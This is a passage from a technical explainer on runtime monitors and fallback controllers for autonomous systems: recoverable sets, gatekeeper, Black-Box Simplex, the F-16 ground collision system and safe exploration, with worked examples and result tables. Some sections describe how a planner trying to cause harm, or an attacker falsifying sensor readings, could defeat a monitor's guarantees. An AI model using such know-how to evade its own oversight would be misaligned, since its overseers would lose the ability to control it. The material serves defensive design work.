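Designers can add a position error directly to the margin, but an error in the fallback's strength requires a larger allowance. If a wet road reduces the braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the car in the example needs 75 metres instead of 63. This extra distance grows with the square of the speed, so a margin that looks generous in slow tests may be much too small at full speed. Both allowances work only for errors with a known limit, and Crenshaw notes that the pendulum prototype had no protection against a faulty or corrupt sensor.

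### Giving control back to the planner

Once the fallback has taken over, the monitor must determine when the planner may resume. Engineers call this "reverse switching", and they use "forward switching" for the hand-over to the fallback. If the monitor used the same threshold for both, control could pass back and forth at almost every check.

Mehmood and colleagues require more slack for the return than for the hand-over. If the forward rule requires a slack of λ, the reverse rule requires more than mλ, where m is greater than 1. Whatever the planner then does, the monitor will not need to intervene at the next m checks, counting the one that returns control. For the cart, λ is 0.35, and with m equal to 2, the planner regains control when W is below 0.3.

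Jäger and colleagues use a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback must stay in control, because two controllers that are each stable can still make a system unstable if they alternate quickly. Their monitor returns control to the planner when this period has passed and the planner's next action would keep the robot in the region they computed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use a monitor with no minimum wait, which accepts the planner's next command as soon as it comes with a backup plan that passes the check.

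#### Whether a hand-over restores slack

These rules prevent rapid switching. Whether they also reverse erosion depends on what the fallback does to slack.

For the car, slack is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2b). While the car brakes at full strength, d falls at v metres per second. The braking distance falls at the same rate, so the slack stays constant until the car stops. Like the drone's flight home, braking preserves slack but cannot add to it.

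Suppose the car passes a check 64 metres from the obstacle and holds its speed. At the next check, half a second later, it is 54 metres away, and the monitor hands over. The brakes take effect at 48 metres and the car stops 8 metres short. If the monitor then returns control, the planner can creep forward, trigger another hand-over and stop closer still. The formula for D gives 0.9 metres at a standstill, so the monitor will not let the planner start from any closer than that. The car never hits the obstacle, but after a few hand-overs it has hardly any room left to manoeuvre. A dwell time would not help, because waiting does not restore the lost distance, and a car that cannot reverse has no other way to recover it.

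The cart's fallback restores slack, because W falls whenever the fallback is in control. From the edge of the ellipsoid, it brings W below 0.3 within about 2.2 seconds. But the planner can push W back above 0.65 in less than a fifth of a second. If the planner does so each time, the cart keeps returning to the part of the ellipsoid where an error in the model matters most.

Designers can make the fallback recover faster. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that existing designs in effect guarantee only that the system will eventually be safe, and only over a small operating region. They build a recovery deadline into the matrix inequalities. At each step of the fallback, the Lyapunov function V must satisfy

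V(k+1) ≤ (1 − α)V(k),

so after N steps it has fallen to at most (1 − α)ᴺ of its starting value. If the cart's fallback acted every tenth of a second and had to bring W from 1 to 0.3 within one second, α would need to be at least 0.113.

Within that requirement, Adhikary and Dey look for the largest region in which the fallback can keep the system. A stricter deadline can shrink this region but not enlarge it, because it rules out some combinations of fallback and ellipsoid. The designer must therefore choose between a fallback that can take over in more states and one that restores slack quickly. Their planner works in a preferred region inside the larger safe one, and the space between the two gives the fallback room to act.

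Adhikary and Dey also prepare several fallbacks that run at different rates, so that the system can save processing time when it does not need the fastest. Changing the rate can itself disturb a stable system, the same problem that dwell times address, so they allow only changes that keep the required rate of recovery.

A faster fallback shortens each recovery but does not limit how often the planner's actions require one. The monitor could count hand-overs, or require more slack before returning control to the planner. For the car, it could withhold control from the planner until a person had cleared the obstacle or moved the car back. The basic safety proof does not need these measures, because it covers any number of hand-overs, but they would address the loss of room that the proof permits.

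### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The system that pulled the unconscious student out of his dive over Arizona must work with a narrow margin. It repeatedly predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take from the aircraft's present state and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

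Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a wide margin would interrupt them constantly. One more second of margin would have started the recovery over Arizona about 900 feet higher, but it would also have started the recovery that early for a conscious pilot who was about to pull up. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third.

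Mehmood and colleagues address needless intervention formally in their black-box Simplex design. A monitor that rejected every action would satisfy their safety theorem, so they also prove a property called transparency: if every command from the planner leads to a recoverable state, the planner keeps control throughout. The proof requires a fallback that finds a safe plan whenever one exists and a monitor that recognises every safe plan. Real systems fall short of both requirements, as the cart's ellipsoid does. The designers of the F-16 system had to use flight tests to determine how early an intervention pilots would accept.

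The pull-up ends in a climb, so the recovery restores slack. The pilot gets control back with more height than at the lowest point of the dive, whereas the car in front of the obstacle regains no distance.

The US Air Force has used the system on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots. These rescues are good evidence that the fallback works from the states in which the monitor hands over control. They are weaker evidence that the margin is the right width, because a count of rescues leaves out unnecessary interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

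## Which recoverable set a check can compute

A monitor would intervene least often if it tested each state against the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some way of acting still keeps the system safe. For the cart on its 4-metre track, the kernel is easy to write down. The cart can stay on the track if its motor, braking at the full 2.5 metres per second squared, can stop it before the end. When the cart is moving to the right, its position and velocity must therefore satisfy

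p + v²/5 ≤ 2,

and the mirror image of this condition applies when it is moving to the left.

On a graph of position against velocity, the kernel has an area of about 24, while the ellipsoid W ≤ 1 has an area of about 14. A monitor that uses the ellipsoid therefore treats roughly 40% of the kernel as already lost. Part of the gap comes from the proof, which leaves out some states that the fallback can rescue. The rest comes from the fallback, which does not always brake as hard as the motor allows.

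The gap depends on the policy as well as the system. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, compared the two sets for a simulated car that could control only its sideways motion. The driving policy they examined could keep the car safe only in a region near the centre of its lane, although other policies could have kept it safe in some states outside that region.

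### The cost of the viability kernel

The standard way to compute the kernel is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from failure. In a simplified version, a computer divides the possible states into a grid and marks the unsafe ones. It then marks every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the kernel. The full method solves a differential equation for

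V(x) = the largest value, over all ways of acting, of the smallest safety margin along the path from x,

and the kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero. The solution also gives the best action in each state, so a designer who has the kernel also has a fallback that can use all of it.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 values for each variable, every extra variable multiplies the work by 100. The cart's two variables give 10,000 states, and a robot moving in a plane, with two positions and two velocities, has 100 million. The F-16 model that Mehmood and colleagues use to test their black-box Simplex design has 16 variables, which would give 10³² states. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, call the problem generally intractable.

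Simulating one fallback avoids the grid. The fallback has one action for each state, so with a known model it follows a single path from any starting state. The monitor only has to simulate the path from the state that the next action would produce. Adding variables adds equations to the simulation, but there is still only one path. Mehmood and colleagues' F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop.

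The check tests whether one state is recoverable under one fallback. The monitor never obtains the full recoverable set, and does not need it to approve or reject an action.

### Where the simulation has to end

A simulation can cover only a limited time, so the monitor also needs a guarantee that the fallback will stay safe afterwards. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from an obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the monitor simulates the fallback for 3 seconds, the car covers 42 metres and hits nothing, so a check for collisions alone would pass. But the car is still moving at 8 metres per second with 3 metres left, and it hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second.

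If the check also requires the car to be stationary at the end of the simulation, it rejects the action with the same 3-second simulation. A longer simulation would have revealed this collision, but no fixed duration is enough for every system. For example, two aircraft on slowly converging courses may stay apart for ten minutes and then collide.

Agrawal and Panagou prove that a limited simulation is sufficient if it ends in the terminal set. This condition can cause needless rejections. If the fallback needs 6 seconds to stop the car and the monitor simulates only 5, the monitor rejects a state that the fallback could have recovered from.

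The system can keep moving inside the terminal set. In one test, Mehmood and colleagues simulate several robots that end each backup plan by moving in straight lines at constant speed. The monitor accepts a plan only if the lines ahead of the robots do not cross. For the F-16s, it requires that, for several seconds, every aircraft has been nearly level and all the distances between aircraft have been growing. If the aircraft then fly straight on, they cannot collide.

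Designers can also enlarge the region in which a simulation may end. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small region where the fallback has been verified. When the planner proposes an action that would leave this region, the fallback takes over. The system then analyses whether the fallback would have been safe from the state the rejected action would have reached. If so, the system adds that state to the region, along with every state the fallback would pass through from there. If not, it tries to find a short sequence of commands that leads back to the region and adds this sequence to the fallback.

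This concentrates the computation on states the planner tries to visit. It reduces needless interventions, but a planner that uses up slack will still move towards the new edge once the monitor allows it.

### Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper

Three widely used methods simulate a fallback but differ in how they use the result. Kim and colleagues show the differences by writing all three in the same notation.

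Backup CBF is short for "backup control barrier function". The monitor simulates the fallback from the present state and records the smallest safety margin along the path, including how far inside the terminal set the path ends. This smallest margin, h, is a measure of slack. The monitor then looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. The less slack there is, the more slowly the system may use it. In practice, the monitor applies a condition of this kind to many separate points along the fallback's path.

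Consider again the car that is 50 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second. Its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which leaves 10 metres of slack. If the planner commands a constant speed, the slack falls at 20 metres per second. With α equal to 1 per second, the slack may fall at no more than 10 metres per second, so the monitor commands braking at 2.5 metres per second squared instead. As the slack approaches zero, the required braking approaches 5 metres per second squared.

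This slows erosion but does not stop it. A planner that always uses as much slack as the rule permits has 3.7 metres left after one second and half a metre left after three. The car also follows a path that neither the planner nor the fallback would have chosen.

Model predictive shielding, the per-step check described at the start, simulates the planner for one interval and the fallback after that. It then either leaves the planner's command unchanged or replaces it entirely. With updates every tenth of a second and no other delay, the planner can hold its speed until the car is 40 metres from the obstacle, when the fallback brakes at full strength.

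The third method, gatekeeper, applies the same test to many possible switching times. It proceeds as follows:

1. The monitor simulates the planner for the longest permitted time, T_H, and then the fallback.
2. If this path fails the test, the monitor shortens the planner's part and tries again.
3. It approves the first path that passes, which is the one with the longest stretch under the planner.
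4. If no path passes, the system continues along the last approved path, which already ends with the fallback.

For the car in front of the obstacle, gatekeeper permits only what model predictive shielding also permits, because waiting never makes it easier to stop. Gatekeeper has an advantage when the fallback does not work now but will work later. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, as long as the switching times gatekeeper tries include the single interval.

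The search takes little computation because the monitor varies only one number. In Agrawal and Panagou's simulations of aircraft flying in formation around defended zones, gatekeeper found nearly optimal paths in 1% of the time a general-purpose optimiser took.

#### The hallway test

Kim and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated hallway. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through repeatedly at 3 metres per second. The only shelter on the way was a pocket in the side wall. If the robot was already at the goal, the fallback kept it near the goal. Otherwise, the fallback drove it to the pocket and kept it there.

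In a second test, a car drove along a clear motorway lane. The fallback would have moved it to another lane, past a vehicle in the lane between. The results are averages over five trials of each test:

| | Backup CBF | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: steps on which the planner's action was kept | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: average approved stretch | n/a | 0.06 s | 6.00 s |
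| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Motorway: steps on which the planner's action was kept | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Motorway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With Backup CBF and model predictive shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but made no progress. With gatekeeper, it sheltered from the first pass and then left for the goal, because the simulation showed that it would arrive in time. On the motorway, the first two methods made the car change lanes although it could safely have continued straight.

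The tests illustrate the difference between the methods well, but they are weak evidence of how large it usually is. There were only five simulated trials, and one of Kim's co-authors, Dimitra Panagou, also helped to develop gatekeeper. The hallway has a second safe place that only the planner drives towards, and trying later switching times helps most in that situation. Kim and colleagues warn that with a short search horizon or widely spaced switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

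### What gatekeeper assumes about the planner

Suppose the drone leaves base with 100 units of charge, and a platform 38 kilometres away has a charger. The fallback still flies only to base, but it can keep the drone parked on the platform once it has landed there, so the platform belongs to the terminal set. Under model predictive shielding with intervals of 1 kilometre, the drone must turn back after 22 kilometres. With a long enough search horizon, gatekeeper approves the whole flight, because the drone will land on the platform with 24 units left.

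For about the last 15 kilometres, the drone is outside the recoverable set, and its safety depends on someone completing the flight to the platform. It has 14 units to spare on that route. If the planner circles for more than 7 kilometres to take photographs, the drone can no longer reach the platform with the required 10 units, and it is already too late to go home.

Whether the planner can do this depends on what the monitor stores. In Agrawal and Panagou's version, gatekeeper sits between the planner and a low-level controller and stores the approved path itself. The controller follows that path until gatekeeper approves another, so any detour the planner proposes has to pass the test first. The approved path is in effect the fallback, and the guarantee depends on the model and on how accurately the controller follows the path.

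Kim and colleagues describe an implementation that stores only the approved length of time. Between searches, the monitor counts this time down and uses whatever command the planner currently gives. This works in their tests, where the planner is a fixed control law that the monitor can simulate. A planner that learns during operation, chooses at random or receives new instructions may act differently from the simulation. The monitor's next search could then find no path that passes, when the last approved path starts from a place the system has already left.

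Model predictive shielding also assumes that the planner behaves as predicted, but only for a single interval, which was a tenth of a second in the hallway. The monitor can remove this assumption by fixing the planner's command for the interval and simulating that command. Gatekeeper can do the same by recording all the commands in the approved stretch and executing those recorded commands. Without the record, its additional approvals are safe only if the planner behaves as predicted, and the fallback was originally meant to remove the need for that.

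### Black-Box Simplex: storing a plan that has passed

Mehmood and colleagues' black-box design stores the commands themselves. Designers also do not need to verify the fallback beforehand. It can be a neural network or an optimiser that sometimes fails, because the monitor checks each plan the fallback produces.

At every step, the monitor already holds a sequence of commands that has passed the check. The system then does the following:

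1. The planner proposes one command.
2. The fallback proposes a sequence that begins with this command and continues with a rescue.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If it is safe throughout and remains safe when the last command repeats forever, it replaces the stored sequence.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it, unless it is the only one left.

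If the fallback produces a bad sequence, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old one. The planner's command runs only as the first step of a sequence that has passed the check, so the monitor never has to predict what the planner will do next. Safety requires a safe sequence at the start and a monitor that accepts only safe ones.

The monitor now treats a state as recoverable if the fallback can find a safe plan from it, even if a state a metre away would need a different plan. A capable optimiser may therefore find safe plans from states close to the edge of the viability kernel, even though nobody has computed the kernel. If the optimiser misses a plan that exists, the planner loses control unnecessarily but the system stays safe.

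In one simulation, twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all twelve arrived. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724, against a required minimum of 1.7. For the F-16 tests, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks that approximate a collision avoidance system designed for pairs of aircraft. They gave each aircraft one copy for every other aircraft:

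| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The monitor required 1,500 feet of separation between aircraft. With three aircraft, it prevented a near collision that the networks alone would have allowed. With four, the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours, while the monitor permitted much more direct routes. The fifteen-aircraft case has 240 state variables, far too many for a grid-based computation.

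The last figure, half a foot above the limit, satisfies the theorem, but a small error in the model or in a position measurement would have broken the requirement. The monitor can allow for errors by computing all the states that a plan might lead to, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. But a stored sequence does not react to what happens while it runs, so an uncertain velocity widens the range of possible positions with every step. A fallback that corrects its course can keep that range narrow.

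### Recoverability, Not Invariance: a region certified in advance

*Recoverability, Not Invariance*, by a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), addresses this last point by certifying a fallback that actively returns to a reference path, such as a cautious route around an obstacle. The planner itself needs no certificate. Before operation, the designers compute a tube of states around the path. From every state in it, the fallback must keep the system safe and bring it closer to the path at a known rate.

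Let L be the distance from the reference path, measured in a way that suits the fallback, and let r be the radius of the tube. If the fallback takes over at time τ, then

L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) L(τ),

where γ is the rate of recovery. At 0.14 per second, the value in the quadrotor test below, the distance halves about every 5 seconds. The fallback thus restores slack, and the designers know how quickly. A disturbance that pushes the system away from the path at a speed of at most γr cannot carry it out of the tube.

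The monitor computes the recovery energy E, which is half the square of L, and compares it with its value E_max at the edge of the tube. If the next check is h seconds away, the planner may continue as long as

E + hE′ + ½Bh² ≤ E_max.

Here E′ is the current rate of change of E under the planner, and B limits how quickly that rate can change. The last two terms serve as a switching margin. They also qualify the Caltech group's claim that the planner needs no model, because B must hold for everything the planner might do before the next check.

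In a two-variable example whose exact viability kernel is known, the tube covered 82.9% of the kernel's area. It was 31.7% larger than the set a Backup CBF obtained by simulating 1.25 seconds ahead. The Backup CBF needed 2.29 seconds to match it. The example is favourable because the controls can act on both variables directly.

#### The quadrotor and the racing car

The quadrotor test consisted of 20 simulated flights past an obstacle whose exact size was unknown. The planner assumed a radius of 0.30 metres. The obstacle's true radius ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 metres, depending on direction, and the fallback allowed for the full 0.80.

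| Method | Flights without collision | Average time to goal | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 0 of 20 | n/a | n/a |
| Backup CBF | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 0.227 m |
| Caltech method | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 0.146 m |

The standard CBF collided because it protected only the 0.30-metre region that the planner assumed. The comparison with Backup CBF is fairer, since both methods had the same planner, fallback and upper limit on the obstacle's size. The Caltech method was 22.5% faster on average and passed closer to the obstacle. In seven flights the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switching time. The monitor switched to the fallback at that point, and the fallback recovered the quadrotor each time.

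The group then tested a full-size driverless racing car in the rain at up to 20 metres per second. The planner followed an aggressive line around the track, and the fallback followed a cautious one. During a 30-minute run, the monitor switched control to the fallback eight times. Error was the car's sideways distance from the cautious line, in metres, plus the rate at which that distance was changing, in metres per second. The median error fell from 0.38 just before the switch to 0.04 after recovery, and all eight recoveries succeeded.

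A test on a real vehicle in poor conditions is stronger evidence than most of this field offers, but eight successes in a row would not be surprising even if the fallback failed one time in ten. The car also used a simplified version of the method. Its monitor relied on the planner's own published predictions of the car's path, so bad predictions could delay the warning. A takeover took about half a second, and a late warning might not leave that much time.

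The proof covers a single switch to the fallback. Eight recoveries in one run mean the planner regained control between them, and the group lists as future work a certified way to return control to the planner.

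## Whether "stay recoverable" works as a test for each step

A deployed system may switch to its fallback many times, and its monitor may approve thousands of actions between switches. A guarantee for the whole run therefore has to hold at every step, whichever component is in control. The per-step check gives such a guarantee by induction if the induction's conditions are met.

Let R be the recoverable set of the fallback, and let xₖ be the state after k steps. The argument has three conditions:

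1. The starting state x₀ is in R.
2. The monitor approves an action only if the system stays safe while the action runs and every state it might lead to is in R.
3. Whenever the monitor rejects an action, the fallback takes over and keeps the system in R.

If xₖ is in R, then xₖ₊₁ is in R too, either because the action passed the test or because the fallback acted. x₀ is in R, so every later state is too. Every state in R is safe, so the system never breaks a safety requirement.

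A theorem by Kim and colleagues supports the third condition for any fallback that can hold the system in the terminal set indefinitely. Suppose the definition of R allows 10 seconds for a rescue, and the fallback has used 3 of them. From the new state, it will reach the terminal set within 7 seconds and can hold the system there for the rest of a new 10-second period, so the new state also meets the definition. This would fail if the system could stay in the terminal set only temporarily, as when an aircraft burns its last fuel in a holding pattern.

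The argument holds for any number of steps, although this changes if each step has a small probability of failure. The monitor also does not need a record of earlier actions, because the present state reflects whatever they used up. When the planner proposes the drone's 23rd leg, the charge and distance already reflect the first 22.

The argument also holds whatever the planner is trying to do, provided that the fallback works as specified, the model covers every outcome, the monitor detects the relevant state, nothing else changes that state between checks, and the specification includes the harm that matters. A planner trying to cause harm would have to make one of these conditions false or find one that was already false.

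### The fallback and the model

At Chernobyl, the fallback at first did the opposite of what the operators expected. More often, a fallback does the right thing but is too weak. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) simulates a mobile phone network in which a learned planner moves load between cells and the network is unsafe when a cell is overloaded. An attacker uses many phones to create real extra traffic in one cell. The monitor had correct measurements and handed over to the fallback when it should have. The fallback kept the network safe with up to 2 additional sessions per period, but not with 5. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control over the network than the planner has, since otherwise it could not undo what the planner did.

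The model has to cover every possible result of an action, including unlikely ones. At 21 kilometres with 58 units of charge, the drone's next leg normally leaves 56 units at 22 kilometres, where the flight home needs 54. If a gust could make that leg use 5 units instead of 2, the drone might arrive with only 53. The monitor should therefore reject the leg, even though the drone would usually still have enough charge to get home.

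A step can also be unsafe even if a way back exists in every possible case. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot with two equally likely maps of its surroundings. Each map contains a way back from the place the robot is about to enter, but the two routes start in different directions, and the robot does not know which map is right. If a wrong turn cannot be undone, no single return policy is safe on both maps.

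Averaging the possible cases hides this danger, as Moldovan and Abbeel also show. Suppose the robot's way back leads through a hatch that is equally likely to be always open or always jammed. A model that averages the two cases treats each attempt as an independent 50% chance, which gives the robot a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten attempts. The true chance is 50%, however often the robot tries.

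### What the monitor can observe

A switching margin can allow for measurement errors whose maximum size is known, but an attacker's false readings may be wrong by any amount. In a mobile network, many of the monitor's readings come from customers' phones. Al-Eryani considers an attacker who can replace the readings on q measurement channels with any values and also influence the planner.

Al-Eryani proves that, with otherwise exact readings, a monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting the planner before the state crosses the switching threshold if and only if the remaining readings, taken over time, still determine the quantity on which safety depends, no matter which 2q channels are removed. Al-Eryani calls this condition 2q-sparse observability with respect to the safety-relevant output.

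The drone example shows why the number is 2q. At 20 kilometres, the drone needs 50 units of charge to get home. Suppose its two charge gauges read 60 and 45, and an attacker controls one of them. Either reading could be false, so the monitor cannot determine whether the drone is recoverable. With a third gauge, the two the attacker doesn't control will match, so the monitor can use their reading. Here q is 1, and removing any 2q = 2 of the three gauges still leaves one that measures the charge.

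The "only if" half of the theorem also assumes the planner can drive the system into the unsafe states that the attack conceals. In one of Al-Eryani's simulated networks, a planner with one or two actuators could not do so.

Al-Eryani tested the attack on a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurement channels. This network could tolerate one corrupted channel, and the attacker corrupted two. Several states then fitted the readings equally well, and the outcome depended on how the monitor treated them:

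| Monitor's rule | Largest load deviation (limit 1) | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the fitting state that the attacker prefers | 52.9 | Never |
| Use an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Hand over if any fitting state is past the threshold | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Hand over when the fitting states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |

The first rule is the worst case, and the ordinary estimate kept the network safe in this test. The third rule detects every dangerous state as long as the true state is among those that fit the readings, even if the network fails the 2q test. But it also lets an attacker stop the system from doing its job by faking danger. For example, a drone that always acts on the lower of its two gauges is safe, but whoever controls one gauge can send it home at any time.

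Designers can reduce the problem by adding measurements that the attacker cannot falsify, such as the counters inside the base stations in Al-Eryani's network. With three such counters, all six channels that relied on phones could be false at once without misleading the monitor. These numbers come from one small simulated network, and the preprint's theorem applies to a linear model, so designers would need to repeat the calculation for their own system.

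Agreement between several planners can't replace trusted measurements. Al-Eryani simulated a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched what the others expected. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When consistent false readings misled all five, no score fell below 0.48, even though the load deviation reached 35 times its limit.

### Changes between checks and harms outside the specification

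A correct approval can become out of date before the action finishes. If a car needs 40 metres to stop and has 50 metres of clear road, it is recoverable. If a lorry then pulls out 35 metres ahead, the car is outside the recoverable set, although its planner made no error. The monitor can guard against this by including the lorry's possible movements when it predicts the results of the car's action. The car then has to slow down at every junction where a lorry might pull out, including the many where none does.

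The guarantee also covers only the harms the designers wrote into the safe set. The drone's safe set concerns its battery, so a flight that scares nesting seabirds off their eggs can stay in the recoverable set throughout. A more accurate battery model would not reveal the problem. Designers can add a minimum distance from the colony, but only if they know the colony is there.

### Three weaker tests

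#### The state is safe now

If a monitor approves any action that leads to a safe state, the induction fails, because there are safe states in which the fallback cannot keep the system safe, as with the car two feet from the wall. Al-Eryani calls confusing safe states with recoverable states a common error in practice. A monitor that waits until the system is in a safe state that the fallback cannot rescue is "late by construction".

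Sometimes the two sets are the same. In a simplified version of Al-Eryani's model, any excess load is multiplied by a factor ρ at each step, and the fallback can hold the system at the limit of 1 if it can remove at least ρ − 1 per step. That is 0.08 when ρ is 1.08 and 0.48 when ρ is 1.48. If the fallback can't remove that much, some safe states already can't be recovered. So before using the simpler test, a designer has to show that the fallback can hold the system at every point on the boundary.

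#### The action costs little slack

If a monitor instead limited how much slack each action may use, any limit that allowed the first outward leg of the drone's flight would also allow the 23rd, because each outward leg uses the same 4 units.

A limit on the total slack used would work. The drone starts with 90 units of slack, so the monitor could stop it after 22 legs, which use 88. But to keep that total correct, the monitor also has to account for slack lost to a headwind and gained by recharging. It is then calculating the drone's current slack, which is the same as testing for recoverability.

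#### The type of action is undoable

A third approach is to classify types of action in advance and allow those that can be reversed. Suppose a company keeps two copies of a file, A and B, and a software agent deletes files to free up disk space. Deleting a copy seems reversible because the agent can recreate it from the other one:

| Copies before | Action | Copies after | Is there a way back? |
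|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Delete A | B | Yes, copy B |
| A and B | Delete B | A | Yes, copy A |
| B | Delete B | None | No |
| A | Delete A | None | No |

If the monitor has labelled "delete one copy" as reversible, it approves both deletions and the file is gone. The label was correct while both copies existed, but the first deletion made it false for the second.

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that find sequences of actions, have a definition that makes this dependence explicit. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define reversibility relative to a set of states S. An action a is uniformly S-reversible if there is one sequence of actions π such that

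π[a[s]] = s

for every state s in S in which a is possible. Here a[s] is the state after the action, and π[a[s]] is the state after the undo sequence. If S contains only the state with both copies, deleting A is reversible. If S also contains the state in which A is the only copy, it isn't.

The monitor can avoid the mistake by testing whether the action is reversible in the present state. It would approve deleting A, then reject deleting B. Unlike the label, this test also works for a sequence of actions. If each action was reversible in the state where it happened, the system can return to the start by undoing the actions in reverse order, as long as nothing has interfered with the undo steps.

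Designers can also make the label accurate by changing the action. If "delete A" is possible only while B exists, it is reversible whenever the agent can perform it. Likewise, "delete B" is reversible if it is possible only while A exists. In general, an action has one undo sequence that works everywhere only if its preconditions include every fact that the action and the undo sequence use or change. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues extend this result from single actions to general types in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*. For example, loading a package onto a truck can be reversed by unloading it, whichever package and truck are involved.

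Two agents can still lose the file if they act at the same time. One checks that B exists and deletes A, while the other checks that A exists and deletes B. Both checks are correct when they run. To prevent this, the system has to let only one agent check and delete at a time, or each check has to allow for what the other agent might do.

Reversibility is also a different requirement from recoverability. A car that cannot reverse can't undo driving forward, but it can drive forward safely as long as it can stop. Conversely, an action may count as reversible even if undoing it passes through an unsafe state, because Faber and colleagues' definition only concerns where the undo sequence ends.

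### What the test leaves open

The induction guarantees safety but not progress. At 22 kilometres from base, the drone has 2 units of slack and cannot fly another leg outward. It can still return safely, but if the lighthouse it was sent to photograph is 24 kilometres from base, the mission has failed. Requiring at least 20 units of slack at all times would make the drone turn back after 17 kilometres. This would give it more protection against errors in the model, but it would stop even farther from the lighthouse.

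A takeover also doesn't undo what has already happened, so a recoverable state may be very different from the one the system started in. Suppose an agent may send customers at most 100 emails an hour, and the fallback suspends its account. The fallback can always act in time to enforce the limit, so every state is recoverable. But if the agent has already sent 99 customers an email with the wrong price, suspending the account only prevents more such emails.

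### The cost of looking for a way back

Simulating one fallback tests whether that fallback works. It is much harder to determine whether any way to recover exists, or which plan achieves the most while preserving one.

#### Exploring without getting trapped

Moldovan and Abbeel consider a robot exploring an environment it only partly knows. Exploration algorithms usually assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This property, called ergodicity, doesn't hold for a helicopter that can crash or a rover that can drive into a crater.

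Their alternative is to allow only exploration policies that preserve a way home with a chosen probability δ. Suppose someone recalls the robot at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the robot reaches home from S_T) ≥ δ.

The probability covers the robot's uncertainty about its environment as well as chance events on the way out and back. The robot is not given a return policy in advance, so it has to find one.

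Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a well-known logic puzzle into a map. In the puzzle, each clause lists three conditions on the variables, at least one of which must hold, and the same variables appear in many clauses. On the map, the way home passes through one wall per clause, and each wall has three doors, one per condition, which are open only if their conditions hold. The robot does not know the values of the variables. It has some chance of getting home if and only if some set of values opens a door in every wall, so working out whether it has a chance solves the puzzle.

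Moldovan and Abbeel also object to defining safety by sets of states. In their counterexample, two policies pass through the same state. One keeps an 80% chance of return, while the other repeats an action until it is certain to end in a state with no way out, so the shared state is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. This is a limit on per-step checks, but it concerns a risk that builds up with repetition, which the induction argument avoids by requiring every possible result to be recoverable.

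Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact requirement with a stricter one that is practical to compute. They use an averaged model of the environment but subtract a penalty wherever the robot is uncertain. The resulting policies are safe but may explore less than they could. In one small example, the method estimated the risk of getting stuck at twice its true value.

They tested it in a simulation of a rover on a real area of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1. The map consisted of squares 20 metres wide, with heights estimated from satellite images. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. It received credit for reducing the uncertainty about the terrain:

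| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without a requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the strictest requirement in the table more than doubled what the rover learned. A rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as one with no requirement, even with the requirement set at 98%. Safe exploration was impossible with it set at 100%. The results come from a single simulated area, and the benefit depends on the area having traps that an ordinary explorer would fall into. Still, they show that preserving a way back can help a planner with its task as well as restrict it.

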